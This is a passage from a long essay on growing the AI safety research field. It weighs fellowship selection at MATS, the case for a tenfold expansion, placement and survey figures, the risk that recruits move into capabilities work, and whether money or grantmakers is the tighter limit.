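Some of the employers MATS interviewed wanted to observe candidates for longer. Others proposed trials of only four weeks, which they thought would let them see four or five times as many people but would produce less research.

It could be worth shortening trials to try more candidates. Suppose an organisation can watch either 20 candidates for three months or 90 for four weeks, and then hires the best one. If judgements after three months have a validity of 0.7, the person hired will on average be 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. The shorter trials would do as well with a validity of only 0.53. That seems achievable when hiring someone to run experiments on an existing project, but much less likely when hiring someone to choose research questions, because four weeks is hardly enough time to choose a question and see whether it was any good.

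In one small case at MATS, direct observation found people whom the written application had missed. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, selects his fellows through a separate process that includes training. In summer 2026, 14 of his trainees failed the stage where MATS scored applications, but 8 of them still made a mentor's list, mostly through Nanda's own process. Nanda was largely confirming his own judgement, so later evidence would be needed to show that he was right and the scores were wrong.

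Employers also asked for structured evaluations from mentors, covering qualities such as research taste, speed, communication and independence. They complained that ordinary academic references are useless because every professor calls their students brilliant. MATS's data loosely fit this complaint. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that, in one cohort of 86 fellows, mentors rated those with a referee from academic AI or machine learning about half a point lower than the others. They rated those with a referee from an AI safety organisation a third of a point higher, but knowing this didn't help predict ratings once MATS took reviewers' scores into account.

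A mentor filling in a form with separate headings may just record the same overall impression under each one. Programmes would probably learn more by asking mentors which decisions the fellow made without help, and how the fellow compares with particular people they have supervised. Mentors will still want their fellows to find jobs, so employers would need to learn which mentors exaggerate. But the forms take little effort, and programmes could later check them against what the fellows went on to do.

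### Longer grants and lotteries

The critic proposed longer funding. In 2011 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similar scientists on shorter government grants. The institute funds researchers for several years and tolerates early failure. Its scientists produced about twice as many papers in the top 1% by citations. But the institute chooses people who have already done outstanding work, so the result supports longer funding for proven researchers more than for newcomers.

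It is usually better to decide on newcomers in stages. Suppose a funder wants to find the five best of 100 newcomers. Supporting all of them for five years would take 500 person-years. Supporting all of them for two years, and then the most promising 30 for three more, would take 290. If judgements after two years have a validity of 0.6, the funder would keep about four of the five best.

The funder could use the person-years it saved to start with 172 newcomers instead of 100. If the extra people were equally good, the staged plan would find about seven people of that quality, compared with five if everyone got five years. The staged plan would do better as long as judgements after two years had a validity above about 0.35.

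Even if researchers need five years to show that they are among the best, that doesn't mean most newcomers need five years of funding. The critic would be right if funders could learn almost nothing from two years of someone's work. Otherwise the field should try many people briefly and keep a generous share of them for longer, including some who haven't yet published anything impressive. The field may currently keep too few, but nobody seems to know how many promising people leave because their funding ends. Waiting five years to identify the best researchers also makes sense only if the field has that much time.

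Another option is a lottery among applicants above a certain standard. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one for its Explorer Grants since 2013. A lottery saves the time assessors would spend on close decisions and gives unusual candidates the same chance as conventional ones. If assessors can't tell which of the remaining applicants are better, a lottery doesn't lower the expected quality of those chosen. MATS's mentors evidently believe they can tell, and on the available evidence they may be partly right.

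Lotteries would also produce better evidence, because following both winners and losers would show how much a fellowship helps. To find out how well scores predict performance, a programme would also have to admit some people with low scores, which would address range restriction.

People who run fellowships have practical objections. Mentors are often volunteers, and the best ones, who are scarcer than good applicants, don't want to work with someone they didn't choose. One organiser, who had rated hundreds of applicants to AI safety courses, liked the idea of following up people who had narrowly missed a place, but was not sure that comparing them with those who had narrowly got in would capture some of the important effects. The organiser roughly estimated that the top three in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Neither the comparison nor a lottery confined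 to applicants near the cut-off would include those three. The organiser also could not recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted who then performed in the top tenth. But such cases would be rare even if the ratings were worthless, because a group of 15 has only one or two people in its bottom tenth, and only about one in ten of them would reach the top tenth.

### What follows from unpredictability

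If nobody can tell which newcomers will become top researchers, a funder can't find another 180 people as good as the top 20 and offer them jobs. This is a serious problem for plans to solve the shortage by recruiting young talent, but a smaller one when recruiting experienced people from nearby fields. Someone who has done machine learning research for ten years has already shown how good they are at it, so the main uncertainty is whether they would choose useful safety questions.

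But the difficulty of finding top researchers can be a reason to admit more people, and it doesn't show that the field has enough of them. If scores were perfect, the imaginary fellowship could fill its first 22 places with the best 1% of its 2,200 applicants, and further places would add no more of them. With a validity of 0.5, it admits only eight of those 22 in its 110 places. Another 330 places, which would raise the share admitted to 20%, would bring in about eight more.

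That is one for every 43 extra places, compared with one for every 14 of the original places. The rate for the extra places would be one in 60 with a validity of 0.2 and one in 50 with a validity of 0.7. So people who disagree about how predictable researchers are can still agree about how many top researchers a fourfold expansion would find among the existing applicants. They are more likely to disagree about whether the other 40 or so people admitted for each one found would do useful work or mainly take up their supervisors' time.

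## Would ten times as many entrants change the outcome?

One LessWrong commenter wanted ten times as many people of the same quality as the top 20 safety researchers, and another doubted that a MATS cohort of 1,000 would change much. Both can be right if very few of the extra 900 fellows would be that good.

If AI safety were as unequal as long-career physics, its top 20 researchers would account for 10% to 16% of its output, and another 180 people like them would raise the total by 90% to 144%. It would take 560 to 890 people of the usual mix to match that increase. An increase that large would make a huge difference, as the first commenter said. But a programme can only admit more applicants, and how much output rises depends on who applies.

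### Counting the people at the top

Suppose 1,000 people enter a field and one of them clears a very high bar. If 10,000 enter instead, and the newcomers are as good and as varied as the first 1,000, about ten will clear it. This tenfold increase holds however high the bar is and however unequal output is.

The best single entrant improves much less. If ability is normally distributed, the best of 1,000 people is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.85. If a standard deviation is 30% of average output, the best person in the larger group produces only 9% more than the best in the smaller one. With a log-normal distribution and σ = 1, the best of 10,000 typically produces about 1.8 times as much as the best of 1,000, and under a power law with α = 2, about 3.2 times as much. So if progress depends on a single exceptional person, tenfold recruitment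 should help a lot only if the tail of the distribution is very heavy. It can help more if progress depends on having many excellent people.

People who join only because the pipeline has grown may also be less able on average than those who would have come anyway. The table shows how the number of people above two ability thresholds would change if a field's intake rose tenfold, assuming that either ability or its logarithm is normally distributed.

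| The added nine-tenths of entrants | People above a bar that 1 in 1,000 now clear | People above a bar that 20 in 620 now clear |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the present entrants | 10 times as many | 10 times as many |
| Half a standard deviation lower on average | 2.5 times | 3.6 times |
| One standard deviation lower on average | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Half a standard deviation lower, but 20% more varied | 13.5 times | 8 times |

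A modest drop in average ability removes most of the gain at the top. In the second row, the 9,000 extra people include only 1.5 who clear the higher bar, compared with one among the original 1,000. But a modest increase in variation in ability can more than make up for that drop. A programme that looked for unusual people in new places might find more top researchers than one that admitted a more uniform group.

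*AI safety undervalues founders*, in which Kidd contemplates growing the field ten- to a hundredfold in eight years, prompted an argument in the comments about whether standards at MATS have slipped. Someone who had taken part in both the fourth and eighth programmes guessed that quality had gone down slightly, and recalled that the fourth had more people who were very impressive but also more who were very incompetent. If that memory is accurate, MATS has been admitting a narrower range of people. Average scores could then rise, as Kidd reports, while the number of outstanding fellows fell. But this is only one person's impression of two cohorts.

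A tenfold MATS would do worse than the first row of the table if it drew on the same applicants. With a validity of 0.5, the imaginary fellowship with 2,200 applicants found eight of the best 22 for its 110 places. With 1,100 places, it would have to take half the applicants and would find about 21 of the best 22, or 2.6 times as many. But the average fellow's later performance would drop from 1.03 to 0.40 standard deviations above the applicants' mean.

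To find ten times as many entrants, the fellowship would need 22,000 applicants of the same quality. Kidd says applications to MATS are growing 1.8-fold a year, and at that rate they would increase tenfold in about four years. But we can't tell from the growth rate whether the later applicants would be as good, which is the main thing we would want to know.

### What the extra people would do

Even if the extra fellows were just as able, they would need mentors, jobs and worthwhile questions.

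MATS says a typical cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. It accepted 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026, so perhaps 370 people applied. If it had accepted them all and kept the same ratio of fellows to mentors, it could have admitted about 440 fellows. That is less than half of the imagined 1,000, and MATS would consider most of their mentors not good enough. This seems a good reason to doubt the value of a tenfold MATS, though the commenter who expressed that doubt didn't mention it.

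The best reason to disagree with the commenter is that some fellows create jobs for others. About 10% of MATS alumni have founded something, according to Kidd. In 2023 MATS listed a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and two new organisations, Leap Labs and Apollo Research, all started by alumni and able to hire others. Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, has said the organisation would not exist without MATS.

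If 1,000 fellows behaved like past ones, about 100 would start an organisation and perhaps another 650 would want to stay in the field. Each founder would have to create six or seven jobs to employ them all. A successful organisation might manage that, but many new organisations fail, several founders often share one, and the salaries would need funding.

The number of good founders probably wouldn't grow in proportion either. A MATS mentor who works on interpretability replied to Kidd that founding an AI safety organisation is very hard, because a founder has to make difficult judgements without a mentor and often never learns which ones were wrong. The mentor could hardly think of an organisation that had done well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Kidd answered that the mentor had few papers and little supervising experience when MATS first approached them, and had since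 become one of the most influential people in the field. Both points seem right, but a programme can make many bets on inexperienced people only if it can withstand most of those bets failing. MATS evidently wants more founders, since its autumn 2026 programme added a track for people who want to start organisations or build the field.

People also disagree about whether there is enough distinct work. Kidd lists research areas that could take more people, including AI control, interpretability and governance, and argues that if ideas are scarce, the field should recruit more widely to find them. One commenter worried that newcomers would instead start the fifth evaluations company or the fourth interpretability laboratory. The commenter thought the neglected problems are, almost by definition, the ones nobody would suggest to a newcomer who asked around. Kidd replied that there are only three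 or four evaluation organisations of a decent size, and that this is few for testing large models that change all the time.

Kidd is more persuasive about evaluations, where the work divides naturally by model and type of danger. Two teams that check the same model for different dangers, such as help with a cyberattack and help with a biological weapon, don't duplicate each other's work. The commenter's worry is more serious for theoretical questions. If nobody knows how to approach a problem, a hundred newcomers who start from the same reading list may try much the same things.

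### Other fields that grew quickly

Research on other sciences gives some reason to expect that ten times as many entrants would produce less than ten times the progress. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) provides the clearest evidence. It examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In fields where many papers appear each year, the same well-known papers tended to stay the most cited. New papers had difficulty getting published, read and cited unless they referred to work that was already widely cited. The few that became highly cited did not do so by gradually gathering attention.

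Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) describes the probable mechanism. Researchers faced with a flood of new papers compare each one with what they already know instead of judging it on its merits, so a truly novel idea has trouble getting noticed.

The size of the effect in AI safety would depend on how much people read. Suppose 620 researchers each write one paper a year and read 100. The average paper then has about 100 readers in the field, or 16% of it. If the field grows tenfold and people read no more than before, the average paper still has about 100 readers, but they make up only 1.6% of the field. A paper's author can then no longer count on most of the relevant people hearing about the paper from someone who has read it.

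This evidence has weaknesses. Citations measure which papers people treat as central, and a stable list of central papers might mean that a field has settled on good foundations. Chu and Evans also acknowledge in their supplementary information that they can't rule out the passage of time as the cause of both the growth and the concentration. A young field may try many approaches, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because of it. AI safety would also still be small next to physics or medicine after growing tenfold.

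The finding fits one complaint about fellowships, however. A mentor who looked around a recent MATS poster session thought a large majority of the projects were fairly shallow. The mentor blamed incentives more than ability, because fellows' careers benefit most from projects that others can quickly recognise as good. That pressure would presumably be stronger if ten times as many fellows competed for the same attention. The mentor had responded by choosing fellows who seemed happy to think for three months without producing anything, which is possible in one small group but hard to imagine doing for 1,000 people.

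*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is often used to argue that extra researchers achieve less and less. In its best-known example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Productivity per researcher fell a lot, but the extra people weren't necessarily wasted, because chips would presumably have improved more slowly without them. The measure is also harsh, because it counts a rise from one billion transistors to two billion as no more progress than a rise from one thousand to two thousand.

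Productivity in chip research fell over more than four decades, as the easier improvements ran out. AI safety would be growing much faster, and most of its problems are new, so the more relevant danger is that people who arrive at the same time duplicate each other's work. If output rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, ten times as many would produce 3.2 times as much, and each would produce about a third of what a researcher does now. Nobody seems to have estimated how output in AI safety actually changes with the number of researchers.

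Evidence from physics is less encouraging about ordinary entrants. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole used citations to test the belief that large numbers of average scientists contribute substantially to scientific progress. They concluded that a relatively small number of physicists produced the work on which later discoveries built. Even minor papers drew disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists.

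Citations are an incomplete record of who contributed, so this result doesn't show that physics could do without most physicists. Authors may cite a famous person for an idea that several people had, and they rarely cite whoever built the apparatus or found a mistake before publication. The result also gives little information about how the eminent physicists came to be in the field. If a field has to try 100 people to find two eminent ones, it needs the other 98 too, even if nobody cites their papers.

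The history of American biomedical research is useful mainly as a warning about careers. Between 1998 and 2003 Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, from about $13.6 billion to about $27 billion. Universities expanded their laboratories and took on more researchers, who then applied for grants of their own. Applications kept rising after the budget stopped growing. By 2006 about one in five succeeded, down from nearly one in three during the doubling.

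This fits the boom and bust pattern Teitelbaum described, though it doesn't show that the additional research was poor. A single MATS cohort of 1,000 could produce the same pattern. The field would absorb the same number of people more easily over several years, particularly if funders said in advance how long their support would last.

### AI safety's own growth

The field as a whole already has something like the commenter's tenfold cohort. A field-builder who reviewed hiring in spring 2026 expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships that year, similar to the estimate by Kairos and Constellation. Nobody seems to publish a yearly total for all programmes, so it's unclear how quickly the number has risen.

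The growth of MATS is easier to follow. Its first four programmes, from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, had about 157 alumni, judging by the response rate to a later survey. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that the extension phase grew from 26 people in the 2023 round to 36 in the 2024 round. If all three programmes in a year had 120 fellows, as the summer 2026 one did, MATS would take about 360 people a year, between four and five times its early rate.

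Other programmes have grown by spending less on each person. SPAR, a remote, part-time programme without stipends, accepted about 300 people in a recent round, about three times as many as MATS. Kidd would bet that the average SPAR participant has significantly less impact on research than the average MATS participant, but acknowledges that other differences between the programmes would make them hard to compare. SPAR could still achieve more per dollar, or per hour of mentors' time.

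Kidd says that the amount of research talent at work is growing by 25% a year, much more slowly than applications from either fellows or mentors. At that rate, the field would be about six times its present size in eight years. To grow tenfold in that time, it would need to grow by 33% a year, and to grow a hundredfold, by 78% a year.

Kidd puts the field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff, well above McAleese's count. If it grows by 25% a year, it would add 500 to 1,000 posts in the first year, enough for between a fifth and a half of the people who finish fellowships in 2026. This estimate leaves out jobs that open when staff leave, and fellows who do a second fellowship or return to a degree. Even so, a further tenfold increase in fellows looks pointless unless the number of posts also grows much faster.

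### What became of the fellows

MATS says on its application page that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but it doesn't explain how it counted them. An earlier figure, for alumni from before 2025, was 80%. The share seems to have fallen only slightly as the programme grew, although the newest alumni have had less time to find work and the definitions may have changed.

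An older figure comes from a better-documented survey. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 72 alumni of the first four programmes replied, 46% of the total, and that 78% of them (about 56 people) were doing alignment research, including independent researchers. If none of the alumni who didn't reply were still in the field, the share of all alumni would be 36%. If all of them were, it would be 90%. The true share is probably nearer the top of that range, because it would be odd if nearly everyone who didn't reply had left, although people who are doing well are more likely to answer.

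More than two-thirds of the alumni had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on LessWrong. Since the programme, just over half had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer.

A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, is harder to interpret. In a summary on the website that holds its selection records, MATS says that 50% to over 80% of respondents reported working at an AI safety organisation, but the table with it gives shares of 83% to 100% in every cohort. The table also shows most respondents working at a frontier AI company, so if it is right, the same job must often count as both. MATS warns that the 123 respondents were mostly engaged or successful alumni, and that the results are best read as an upper limit.

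When asked what had helped, 32 people cited the better research or technical skills they gained at MATS, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. If ten times as many people went through MATS, the skills would be just as valuable, but the line on a résumé would be worth less, because part of its value is that most rival candidates don't have it. A larger MATS would therefore help each fellow less, even if the teaching were equally good.

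Other programmes report outcomes that are difficult to compare. LASR Labs, which runs a technical fellowship in London, says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, which trains people for European policy work, gives 58 of 83, or 70%. BlueDot says that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term. Its courses are also shorter and less selective than a fellowship, so a lower figure isn't necessarily a worse result.

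### The missing control group

None of these figures measures the programmes' effect. People who get into a competitive fellowship are usually able and keen, and might have entered the field without it. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend.

In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety reviewed what 17 of these programmes had published about themselves. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave the full cost of each outcome. The specialist estimated that the programmes had received at least $70 million between them. The specialist did the search alone, partly with AI, but checked the figures against the programmes' own pages. Nobody in the long discussion that followed pointed to a control group that the search had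 missed.

The specialist pointed out that a placement enlarges the field only if the person would not otherwise have entered it and nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the post. Suppose that 75 of 100 fellows get jobs in the field, that 45 of them would have done so anyway, and that 20 of the other 30 posts had an equally good runner-up. The programme has then added ten people, although it can truthfully report 75 placements. These numbers are invented, but many junior posts attract several hundred applicants, so good runners-up must be common.

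Kidd replied that MATS aims mainly to get talented people into safety careers sooner, and doesn't claim that each of them would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The 2024 survey offers some support for this, since 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. utilistrutil also reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But "possibly" could cover almost any degree of doubt, and fellows can't easily know what they would have written without the program.

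Saving time is valuable if dangerous AI systems may arrive within a few years. But saving someone six months is a much smaller benefit than giving the field a researcher for ten years, and anyone arguing for tenfold expansion needs to make clear which benefit they expect.

As a remedy, the specialist proposed comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Programmes already have the scores, and could check public profiles to see who works in the field 18 months later. This is close to the right comparison for deciding on a small expansion, because a slightly larger programme would admit the people just below the line. It would be less informative about a tenfold expansion, which would admit people much further down the list.

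Most cohorts are too small to give a clear answer. With 100 people on each side of the line and about two-thirds of them in the field later, a study would reliably detect a difference of about 18 percentage points but could easily miss a difference of 10. Several programmes would have to pool their data. Coefficient Giving has reportedly made detailed assessments of MATS but hasn't published them, so outsiders can't check whether they avoid these problems.

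Kidd said that he would welcome an independent evaluator but doubted that a suitable one would be easy to hire. He also said that the most important results often take 6 to 18 months to appear. This delay isn't a strong objection, because MATS had been running for more than four years by then, and the results for its early rejected applicants should already exist.

### Would growth lower standards?

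A 2022 memo argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the field, and Kidd thinks the memo was influential. He says he doesn't really understand the concern. If courses attract many weak candidates, he argues, later programmes and funders can turn them away, and forums can moderate more strictly. Most clever people don't work on AI safety, so growth needn't lower average quality. Even if it did, he would still expect the total effect to be better.

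Critics replied that filtering takes skilled people's time, and that assessors who have to reject more applicants will overlook more good ones. One critic with grantmaking experience thought that people who feel the field owes them a place would learn to imitate whatever assessors look for. People put more effort into looking like good candidates as the rewards grow. The critic compared this to a market in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones.

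Kidd said that MATS had raised its bar for four years without feeling much pressure from rejected applicants to lower it. But the critic was more concerned about applicants who get in by preparing for the test, which a programme wouldn't notice at the time. Another commenter observed that investment banks and trading firms face the same problem and seem to cope. Those firms find out fairly soon whether someone makes money, however, while a safety programme may wait years to learn whether research was useful.

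Another objection is that a research field's culture could suffer if the field grows faster than its experienced members can pass on what they know. This happened on Usenet, an online discussion system where new students used to arrive each September and gradually learn the customs. From 1993 newcomers arrived all year round, in numbers too great for the regulars to teach, which became known as "Eternal September".

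The faster a field grows, the fewer experienced people it has to teach each newcomer. If nobody leaves, a field that grows by 21% a year, as McAleese estimated for technical staff, has 17% of its people in their first year at any time. Kidd's lower target, tenfold growth in eight years, requires 33% a year and would raise that share to 25%, which looks manageable. The hundredfold target requires 78% a year, which would raise the share to 44% and leave only slightly more than one experienced person for each newcomer throughout the eight years. If the field grew tenfold in a single year, the share would be 90%, and each experienced person would have nine newcomers to teach.

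The critic thought the damage had already begun. They claimed that by the end of a MATS programme, half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd said this was incorrect, but agreed that fellows now spend much more time on experiments and less on strategy than they did three years earlier, and thought this was good. Strategy workshops had attracted little interest. The person who had attended two programmes said a few people in the later one seemed never to have thought about the danger, but most were very concerned, and a significant minority had apparently pre-ordered a new book about it.

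Much of this is a disagreement about what a good researcher is. Fellows will look better each year to mentors who need someone to run experiments, but worse to people who want colleagues with their own view of the problem. A tenfold programme would probably widen this difference, because technical skill is easier to test at scale than independent thinking. MATS said in 2023 that fellows' research plans had to explain which danger their project addressed and how it would help, and that it told fellows to learn their mentors' views without deferring to them. These are sensible precautions, but a plan shows only that someone can write down a reason. MATS has published no measure of whether fellows think more independently as a result.

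### Fellows without jobs

In 2023, MATS also replied to the objection that it was training more people than the field could employ. It said that alumni were founding organisations, that growing interest in AI would bring new employers and funders, and that someone who returned to a university or company with better skills still counted as a success.

Part of this has come true. The field has grown a great deal since, and the hiring figures for MATS alumni show no sign that there are too many of them for the jobs available. But MATS is one of the most selective programmes, so its alumni would be among the last to go without work. Employers told MATS in late 2025 that there was a shortage of supervisors. This probably affects people from less well-known fellowships first, and no one has systematically tracked what happens to them.

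Kidd has acknowledged that rejection can be hard on people trying to enter AI safety. Someone rejected by Harvard or Google can go to another good university or company, he wrote, but AI safety is so small that it may offer no second choice. Often the best option left is a doctorate or an ordinary technology job, which can be deeply unsatisfying for someone who thinks time is short. He proposes making the field larger. That would help if employers and second-tier programmes grew along with the courses, but expanding only the courses would put more people in the same position.

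### People who go on to build AI

The most serious objection is that recruiting more people could make AI more dangerous. Someone who studies machine learning to make it safe may end up helping a company build more powerful systems.

Only one of the 72 MATS alumni in the 2024 survey was working on AI capabilities (making systems more powerful), and Kidd later estimated that about 2% of all alumni did such work at the leading companies. In 2023 MATS argued that most of its fellows would have worked in AI regardless, since the median fellow was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. MATS also paid much less than an industry internship and advertised mainly in places where people were already worried about AI.

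MATS judged one additional typical fellow working on safety to be worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. It argued that safety had more easy gains left and that most capabilities researchers work on something unimportant, such as image generation. The second reason doesn't apply to people whom a leading AI company hires to improve its best models, and they are the ones critics worry about.

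A commenter elsewhere defended growth with an invented example in which a programme adds 500 people to a group of 10,000 capabilities researchers and another 500 to a group of 1,000 safety researchers. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. A ratio isn't quite the right measure, because capabilities researchers also reduce the time left for safety work. But if 5% more of them cut that time by about 5%, the safety field has 50% more people working for 95% as long, and does about 43% more work. Growth therefore helps in this example even though half of the recruits go into capabilities research. It would help much less if those 500 were far more able than the typical capabilities researcher, as graduates of a selective programme might be.

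The result depends even more on how one counts people who do safety research at AI companies. By Kidd's figures, about 80% of alumni work on AI safety, 22% of all alumni do so at for-profit companies, and 2% work on capabilities. If the people at companies count as safety researchers, there are 40 alumni in safety for each one in capabilities. If they count as capabilities researchers, because their work mainly helps the companies sell more powerful systems, the ratio is about 2.4 to one. Kidd leans towards the first view, and the critics lean towards the second for at least some companies. A tenfold programme would multiply whatever good or harm these people do, so the 2% figure is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

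Recruiters may not know in advance which kind of influence they will have. One commenter helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute run workshops for potential researchers between 2018 and 2020. The workshops' clearest effect was on a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety and left saying they would work on it. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and was still there years later. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm. But if a few people account for much of what a field achieves, a few recruits could also account for much of the damage. An average over 72 alumni would be unlikely to include them.

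The safeguards that MATS described in 2023 would also be harder to keep in a much larger programme. MATS needed only a few dozen people, so it could rely on those who had already read about the dangers of AI. To fill 1,000 places with equally able people, it would have to recruit among those who mainly want a good job in machine learning, and the companies that build AI offer the most such jobs.

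## Is money, supervision or grantmaking the tighter limit?

The LessWrong commenter who doubted that a tenfold larger MATS would change the field thought it would change if the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund had ten times as much money. Others have since argued that the main shortage is of grantmakers, of senior researchers to supervise newcomers, or of founders and managers. The tightest limit has probably changed since 2024, because the field now has far more money.

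### The case for money in 2024

The commenter had good evidence at the time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away money on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and other donors. It asks outside "recommenders" to judge how well each applicant would serve Tallinn's charitable goals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was a recommender in 2021. He found few great opportunities and could give as much as he wanted to everything he thought good.

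When he returned in 2024, he found "an embarrassment of riches" (*The Big Nonprofits Post*, Zvi, 2024). He had more than twice as many applications, their quality was consistently higher, and nearly all the applicants wanted to expand. A year later, he reported still more good applications, many from organisations that were outgrowing what the fund could support (*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi, 2025). This is one person's judgement, but he doesn't seem to always think money is short, since he reached the opposite conclusion when he did the same job in 2021.

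Benjamin Todd, another recommender in 2024, partly explained the change in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*. He wrote that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation that Coefficient Giving advises. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on digital sentience, and the community around LessWrong, among others. Todd estimated that groups it no longer supported faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in that round. If so, an extra dollar probably did a lot more good among those groups than elsewhere. They were short of money, but this doesn't show that an interpretability group was short of money too.

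The Long-Term Future Fund fills a different gap by making small grants. Between January 2022 and April 2023 it recommended about $13 million in more than 300 grants, an average of at most about $43,000. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* points out that other funders often set minimum grants too large for small projects, and that schemes such as OpenAI's Fast Grants often don't last. A bigger budget would matter most to people who need a year's salary to continue their own research.

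None of this shows what ten times the budget would achieve. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the best data on that question, because its recommenders estimate how much good each further dollar would do for each applicant. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* explains that the fund used these estimates after its 2025 round to simulate a larger budget. One scenario added $5 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the round at about $34 million, of which 86% went to AI, so the simulated increase was about 15%, compared with the 900% increase the commenter was talking about.

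Returns would presumably fall as the budget grew. If the value of the last dollar halves each time the budget doubles, increasing the budget from $34 million to $340 million would do as much additional good as spending $78 million at the present rate of return. That would still be a large gain, but only about a quarter of what the added money would achieve if returns stayed constant.

### How much money there is in 2026

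In May 2026 the head of one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams wrote *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which is partly a job advertisement. Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI work that year, and it was also advising dozens of other funders, some with billions to give.

Ten times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round would be about $340 million, and ten times the Long-Term Future Fund's earlier yearly rate would be roughly $100 million. Coefficient Giving alone was planning to spend about twice the total the commenter had imagined for both funds. The comparison is imperfect because Good Ventures won't pay for everything those funds support. But the people directing this money mostly complain about something other than running out of it, which suggests that money is no longer the main limit on ordinary technical research.

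More money may come from the staff of AI companies. *What's wrong with grantmaking* predicts that when Anthropic goes public, a few thousand people will be able to sell their holdings, and a meaningful fraction will want to give to AI safety. It adds that no philanthropic field this young has successfully handled so much new money. Nobody knows yet how much these people will give, or whether they will favour work their employer likes.

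Some parts of the field are still short of money. One Anthropic employee wrote that research charities had plenty of money while groups that lobby for legislation still had far too little, and advised individual donors to give to the lobbying groups instead. American donors can deduct gifts to charities from their taxable income but not gifts to most lobbying groups, which probably contributes to the gap.

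### Too few people to give it away

A grantmaker investigates proposals and recommends which ones a donor should fund. Grantmakers may also ask for a bigger or smaller plan, think of a new project and look for someone to start it, or advise groups they already support. One grantmaker who left Coefficient Giving in early 2026 had spent about a third of their time on work that didn't directly involve grants.

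One person estimated, in 20 minutes and with little confidence, that 30 to 60 people worldwide were doing the equivalent of full-time work on AI safety grants. Including programme leaders and advisers would raise the estimate to 70 to 90. If 30 to 60 people direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million.

The former grantmaker had regularly seen plausibly good enough proposals rejected or left waiting too long because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient Giving closed an open call for AI governance proposals so that its staff could spend more time creating projects. In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours expects that much of the new money could take years to reach anyone.

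According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, each new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, the money would usually go unspent for another year. The organisation often hired fewer people in a round than it had planned, and it had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

The $30 million overstates what a grantmaker adds, because without the grantmaker the money would still be granted, but later. If waiting a year makes the money 20% less useful, a grantmaker who prevents that delay adds the equivalent of $6 million, which is still many times any plausible salary. If the backlog keeps growing, some of the money will wait much longer than a year.

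Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was puzzled by this. In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, he named five organisations, including METR, Apollo and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. The fund's temporary staff look into such groups for a month or two and then give them millions. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do it too, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop.

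The head of the Coefficient Giving team gave several reasons why a good organisation might still want money. It might be looking for other donors so as not to depend on one. It might have worthwhile uses for the money that are less valuable than Coefficient Giving's other options. It might have found new uses since its last grant, and staff couldn't recheck for these every few months. Or it might already be waiting in the queue. Most of the new staff on the team would also design projects and find founders, which takes much more time per dollar than answering applications.

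Alexander seems right about established groups. Deciding whether METR can use another $10 million shouldn't require a new specialist, and two of the reasons in the reply have little to do with grantmakers' time. But his five examples would absorb $50 million, a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving expected to direct that year. The shortage of grantmakers is a more convincing explanation for why projects that need a founder and a plan don't get started.

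Another sceptic extrapolated McAleese's headcount to about 1,400 workers and compared it with roughly 50 grantmakers. That is one grantmaker for every 28 workers, which doesn't sound like a shortage. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that a better comparison would be with the people who could work in the field if someone funded them. That is the right group, but it's much harder to count. Grantmakers' workload also depends on how many decisions they make and how difficult those decisions are. Renewing a grant to a group of 30 people may take a few days, while funding 30 strangers separately could take months.

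#### Faster decisions

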